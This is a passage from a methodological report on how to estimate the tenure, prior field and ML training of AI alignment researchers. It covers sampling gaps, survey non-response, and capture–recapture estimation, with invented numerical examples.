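Even perfectly tagged job advertisements would describe vacancies rather than current staff. A company where 90 of the 100 safety staff trained in ML might advertise for ten security specialists and two ML researchers, so most of its advertisements would be for security. Something similar may have happened at the six AI companies, where information security was the most common tag, at 49%.

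It is unclear whether employers' demand for ML skills should raise or lower an estimate of how much ML training researchers have. Employers may keep asking for these skills because few researchers have them, or because every researcher needs them and the field is growing. Barnes's respondents mentioned Mandarin speakers because they had too few, whereas the companies that wanted Iterators with a strong ML background may already have employed many and needed more to work through a backlog of experiments.

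Advertisements also miss many hires. According to MATS, AI companies separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into their products, and they fill the second kind of role largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. These engineers may have years of ML experience, but the company may not publicly advertise the safety roles they move into. Other organisations fill posts privately, and senior jobs are probably the least likely to appear on the board. A single posting can also lead to several hires, or an employer can advertise the same vacancy more than once.

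Employers' wishes also changed much more than the field's workforce did between early 2024 and late 2025. At the start of that period, few organisations wanted more Connectors. By the end, most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. One reader of the 2024 report doubted whether existing organisations were the right ones to ask, and compared asking them to asking a company how many chief executives it needs.

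### Experimental and theoretical work

Researchers who train models or study their internals use ML engineering every day. Someone proving theorems about idealised agents may not need any, but a theorist who wants to explain how neural networks learn has to know a lot about them. Yams and colleagues think most Connectors can design and run experiments, even if their main contribution is conceptual. There may therefore be few researchers who could manage without any ML.

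Within experimental work, data from MATS suggest that different projects reward ML skills about equally but differ in what else they reward. Its mentors work in "streams", each with its own research area, and rank the applicants they would like to take. MATS estimated how strongly each mark predicted whether an applicant would be ranked, while holding the other marks constant:

| Type of stream | Applicants ranked | ML engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics |
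|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 41 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 60 | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Control and oversight of AI | 59 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

These are logistic regression coefficients, so a coefficient of *b* means that an applicant whose mark is one standard deviation higher has *e*^*b* times the odds of being ranked. The odds are 26% to 36% higher for ML engineering and more than three times as high for mathematics in interpretability streams.

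With so few ranked applicants, the small differences between the ML coefficients could easily be due to chance. The coefficients probably also understate how much ML matters, because MATS had already used the ML mark to choose which applicants to send to the streams, which removed many of the weakest.

The analysis has no group for theory streams. MATS publishes separate totals for applicants interested in theory, but not their marks for ML. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 people chose the experimental track, of whom 107 received offers, and 687 chose theory, of whom 36 received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, and MATS made only 126 offers in all, so at least 17 of the 36 theory applicants who received offers had also chosen experimental work. Comparing the two tracks would therefore count many people twice.

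Surveys and employers provide no better comparison. Bo and colleagues grouped mathematical proofs with model training. The 2024 interviews mostly covered employers who wanted people to run experiments, and yams and colleagues believed there were few openings for purely theoretical researchers. Theorists who work independently or hold ordinary university posts would rarely appear in hiring data, however much ML they know.

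## Whom the sources miss, and how that shifts the estimates

Every source on alignment researchers reaches some of them much better than others. AE Studio recruited on forums, McAleese listed organisations, publication analysts searched conference papers, and Clay looked up former fellows. The table compares how well these sources, and the survey of AI safety and ethics experts by Bo and colleagues, reach six easily overlooked groups.

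| Group | Berg and colleagues (AE Studio) | McAleese's 2025 list | Conference papers | Clay's fellowship profiles | Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff who publish little | A few | Only as estimated team sizes | No | Only former fellows | Seldom |
| Academics outside the forums | Seldom | Only in listed groups | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
| Researchers who publish in Chinese | Probably not | One group in China | Only their English papers | Probably few | Seldom |
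| Senior people with little time | Some | Only as part of team sizes | Yes, if they still publish | Seldom | Some |
| Part-time independents | Yes | Almost none | Seldom | Only former fellows | Possibly |
| People who have left | No | No | Yes, but with no leaving date | Some | No |

A source can include people without describing their experience. McAleese's list, for example, covers company staff who never publish, but gives only a rough number for each team and no start dates or earlier jobs.

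### How each gap changes the estimates

The next table gives the likely error when a study leaves a group out. "Too low" means the estimate would be lower than the true figure for the whole field.

| Group left out | Tenure | Prior field | ML training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff who publish little | Unknown | Too few software and ML engineers | Probably too low |
| Academics outside the forums | Too low if their earlier work counts, probably too high if not | Too few people from other areas of ML | Too low |
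| Researchers who publish in Chinese | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Senior people with little time | Too low for alignment veterans, too high for recent converts | Too few people with long careers | Probably too low |
| Part-time independents | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly too high |
| People who have left | No effect on figures for current members | No effect | No effect |

It is unclear how including company staff would shift the tenure estimates, because some engineers have only just moved over from product teams, others have built safety systems for years, and nobody has published the proportions.

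For academics, the direction depends on whether their earlier work on subjects such as robustness counts as alignment.

Part-time independents include people who have written about alignment on forums for a decade and people still hoping for a first job. Some are theorists who need little ML, so a study that omits them may slightly overstate how much ML training alignment researchers have.

Almost every source covers China poorly. In the earlier edition of its analysis, ETO found Chinese authors on 12% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and on 20% of the most cited tenth, even though it left out articles published only in Chinese. By contrast, 91% of the experts surveyed by Bo and colleagues were in North America or Europe, and AE Studio's respondents named no Chinese employers. The Chinese workforce is also changing. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered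 a new safety department at the technology company ByteDance. People in a new department may have short tenures, but they could equally have moved from older safety teams.

### Evidence on senior people who don't respond

The best evidence on busy senior people comes from two surveys of ML researchers. The organisers of both looked up public information about a random sample of people who hadn't answered.

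Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed authors from two leading ML conferences and compared respondents with 399 non-respondents. Respondents had started their doctorates an average of 8.6 years earlier, compared with 11.1 years for non-respondents. Since 79% of those invited didn't respond, the average for everyone invited was about 10.6 years, two years more than the respondents' figure. Non-respondents also had about 65% more citations.

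Grace and colleagues called these differences small. That is reasonable for a survey about the future of AI, because they found that seniority didn't predict people's forecasts, but an error of two years would be serious in a study of experience.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, using 446 non-respondents.

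| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Currently doing a doctorate | 33% | 20% |
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |

A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations, so the measure tends to rise over a career. The last two rows add up to more than 100% because some people work in both academia and industry. When Zhang and colleagues considered all these characteristics together, people with a low h-index or an academic job were still more likely to respond, but doctoral students no longer clearly were. Students may therefore have been overrepresented mostly because they had published less.

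*Skilled and Mobile* (2021) describes the surplus of academics as a common bias in surveys of AI talent. It uses the same 446 non-respondents, so its results aren't independent confirmation.

Both surveys measured experience in research rather than time in alignment. They suggest that a survey of alignment researchers would understate career age and miss some people who moved into alignment from other fields. They don't show that it would understate time in alignment, because a professor who is too busy to answer may have taken up alignment only last year. Both surveys also emailed everyone on a list, whereas a survey advertised in a forum post may attract a different mix of people.

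### People who have left

A study of today's alignment researchers should leave out people who have left the field. If 100 people joined in 2022 and 40 of them remain, only those 40 belong in a calculation of current tenure. The other 60 matter only for questions about the past, such as how many people joined in 2022 or what share stayed.

Retention figures need to include people who left the field. These people are harder to find than those who stayed, so the figures are usually too high. If an analyst found all 40 researchers who stayed but only 20 of the 60 who left, the retention rate would appear to be 67% instead of 40%.

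Even a perfect survey of current members can overstate how long people usually stay in a field. Suppose 100 people join every year, of whom half leave after one year and half after nine. Once the field's size is stable, it has 500 members, and 450 of them (90%) are people who will stay for nine years, although only half of those who join stay that long.

Publication records and old profiles can also keep former researchers in the sample. If someone published one safety paper in 2021 and then went into finance, an analyst who counts from the first paper to today would credit them with five years in the field. To avoid this, the analyst needs evidence of recent work, such as a current job in the field or a paper from the past two years.

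### Why agreement between sources can mislead

Sources on alignment researchers may agree even if they are wrong, because forums, fellowships and reading lists in the field draw on overlapping networks and so could miss the same people. MATS, for example, is involved in several of the main sources. Its director gave McAleese data for his headcount, its alumni make up a third of Clay's profiles, and its members were among those who answered AE Studio's survey.

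AE Studio found nearly all its survey respondents on LessWrong. *What holds AI safety together?* checked its corpus against several reading lists, including LessWrong's own selection of its best posts on AI safety. One reader pointed out that the corpus therefore reflected what people around LessWrong and a few prominent researchers regard as canonical, and that this affected the conclusions. Someone outside these circles could easily be missing from both the survey and the corpus.

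Surveys that reach the same part of a field can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose half of a field's members belong to a close network, and 60% of that half have been in the field for less than two years. Among the other half, the share is 30%, so the figure for the whole field is 45%. A forum survey and a study of fellowship alumni that both reach only the network would each give an estimate of about 60%. More surveys through the same channels would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would stay near 60%.

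AE Studio's survey and one reconstruction of growth from McAleese's list both put about 60% of people at under two years in the field. Their close match is weaker evidence for that figure because both leave out most academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. If many of those academics took up the subject recently, both figures are too low.

Conference papers cover many more of these people and suggested a much larger share of newcomers. Much of that gap may come from using first papers as start dates, but comparing two sources drawn from the same network would probably never have revealed it.

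### Estimating how many people are on no list

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For people, being on a list takes the place of being caught:

> *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people on the two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2017) calls this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate.

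Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff pages list 300 alignment researchers, conference papers list 200, and 60 people appear in both. The staff pages include 60 of the 200 authors, or 30%. If they also include 30% of the whole field, the field has 300 / 0.3 = 1,000 people.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the simplest version of the method, all of which are doubtful for alignment researchers.

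- **Nobody joins or leaves between the two lists.** If 10% of the people in the field left between them and newcomers took their places, the estimate would be about 11% too high.
- **Everyone has the same chance of being on a given list, and that chance is above zero.** An engineer with no papers and no public profile has no chance of appearing on either list, so the overlap contains no information about such people.
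- **Being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other.**
- **The analyst matches people correctly.** If the analyst overlooked 12 of the 60 matches in the invented example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,250. AE Studio's survey was anonymous, so its published answers can't serve as one of the lists.

The third assumption is the hardest to defend. Chatterjee and Bhuyan give the example of people who test positive for hepatitis A and then go to hospital. Laboratory and hospital records are likely to contain the same people, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Alignment fellows may similarly start posting on forums because of their fellowship.

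Lists can overlap too much even if neither influences the other. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that this happens when some people are easier to find than others on both lists. The invented field in this table has 2,000 researchers, half of them in a close network:

| | In the network | Outside it | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
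| On a list of fellowship alumni and safety staff | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| On a list of forum authors | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| On both | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,429 |

Within each half, the lists are independent. In the network, for example, 50% of people are on one list and 40% on the other, so 20% are on both. But when the analyst combines the two halves, the lists share 210 people, while independent lists of the same length would share only 150. The extra overlap lowers the estimate to 600 × 500 / 210 = 1,429, which misses 571 people.

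Estimating each half separately and adding the results gives the right answer, but the analyst has to know who belongs to the network. A real estimate would also be unstable because the overlap outside the network is small. With 5 matches instead of 10, the estimate for that half would double.

Some pairs of lists overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. If companies discourage their safety staff from publishing, few people will appear on both a list of company staff and a list of authors. In the first example, an overlap of 30 instead of 60 would have doubled the estimate from 1,000 people to 2,000.

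Analysts can't tell from two lists alone whether the lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three, so that analysts can test which pairs overlap more or less than expected. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* did this by comparing eight statistical models. But a third list helps much less if it comes from the same network as the other two. For alignment, lists of forum users, conference authors and confidential company staff lists would be a better combination than lists of forum users, former fellows and authors from a community reading list.

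### A survey that would do better

A better survey would sample from several lists, since no single list covers the field. Organisers could combine lists of people who have written safety papers, including papers in Chinese, with lists of company and university staff, former fellows, grant recipients and regular forum writers. They would then remove duplicates and ask each person how many hours they had recently spent on alignment. AI companies refused to give Olson even their headcounts, so they might share staff names only with an independent statistician who promised to keep them private.

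For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They invited people from three conferences, members of a Greek AI association and 100 of the most cited AI authors. In most groups, each person got a unique link, so the organisers could see who had responded and avoid inviting anyone twice. They also followed up with a random selection of non-respondents. But if someone belonged to two groups, their answer counted in both, so the combined results may count some people twice.

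Their survey also shows how pooling the answers can mislead. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) received 20% of the invitations but gave 42% of the answers, while members of the Greek association received 46% and gave 15%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, so attendees knew who was asking. The median conference attendee gave a 90% chance that AI would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of matching them, compared with 50% for the most cited authors. An alignment survey run by a well-known community organisation could have a similar imbalance between forum users and outsiders.

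Stratified sampling can correct for this. Organisers divide the population into groups, sample each one separately, and weight the answers by the group's true size. Suppose they survey 100 of 200 independent researchers and 100 of 1,000 academics. Each independent respondent then represents two people, and each academic ten. If 70% of the independents and 40% of the academics are newcomers, the unweighted share of newcomers is 55%, but the weighted share is 45%. Field reported academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately for a similar reason, but the safety group had only ten people.

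A survey can invite similar numbers of people from each group and still get an unbalanced sample. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked about research priorities in AI reliability and security, invited roughly equal numbers of experts in each area, but response rates differed between areas. Only 53 people answered, and some may have received the survey from a colleague rather than the organisers. An alignment survey would need a unique link for each invitee and a target number of responses from each group.

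Survey organisers should ask for dates instead of years of experience. Respondents could give the month and year of each possible starting point, from first serious reading to first full-time job, along with any long breaks, so that organisers could calculate tenure under any definition. Organisers should also ask about earlier jobs, degree subjects and each kind of ML training, and record what people learned before entering the field separately from what they learned afterwards. To measure retention, they would contact everyone on an old staff or fellowship list, including people who had left, and ask whether and when they stopped.

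An invitation that mentions alignment may put off people who don't use the word. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) told AI researchers only that the survey was about AI, but very few took part. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) did better by approaching randomly chosen people at conferences and sending two reminders to those who agreed to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) notes that surveys with longer invitation lists tend to get lower response rates.

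| Survey | People invited | How the organisers found them | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | 406 | Random attendees of three conferences who gave an email address | 40% |
| Müller and Bostrom | 549 | Four groups | 31% |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,634 | Authors at two conferences | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3,030 | Authors at two conferences | 17% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Over 20,000 | Authors at leading AI venues | 15% |
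| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | About 9,400 | Authors at leading ML conferences | 6% |

The 40% response rate leaves out anyone who refused to give an email address, so the true rate was lower. Even at 40%, most people wouldn't answer, so organisers would need to choose a random sample of non-respondents, look up their careers, and try to get answers to two or three short questions by phone or through a colleague.

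Surveyors could also reweight the answers using what they know about everyone they invited. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey of scientists in many fields, had data on the publications, citations, academic age and earlier AI use of both respondents and non-respondents. The analysts estimated how likely each type of person was to respond and gave more weight to the types who rarely did. If one in ten professors and one in three students responded, each professor who responded would count for ten people and each student for three. This would not correct for unmeasured differences between respondents and non-respondents, such as attachment to the community.

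None of these surveys asked when people entered alignment, and no study of alignment researchers appears to have combined all the parts of this design. The closest precedents are the checks on non-respondents by Grace and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. The same approach would work for alignment if the organisers had a list of everyone they invited, but organisers who post a survey on a forum never have one.
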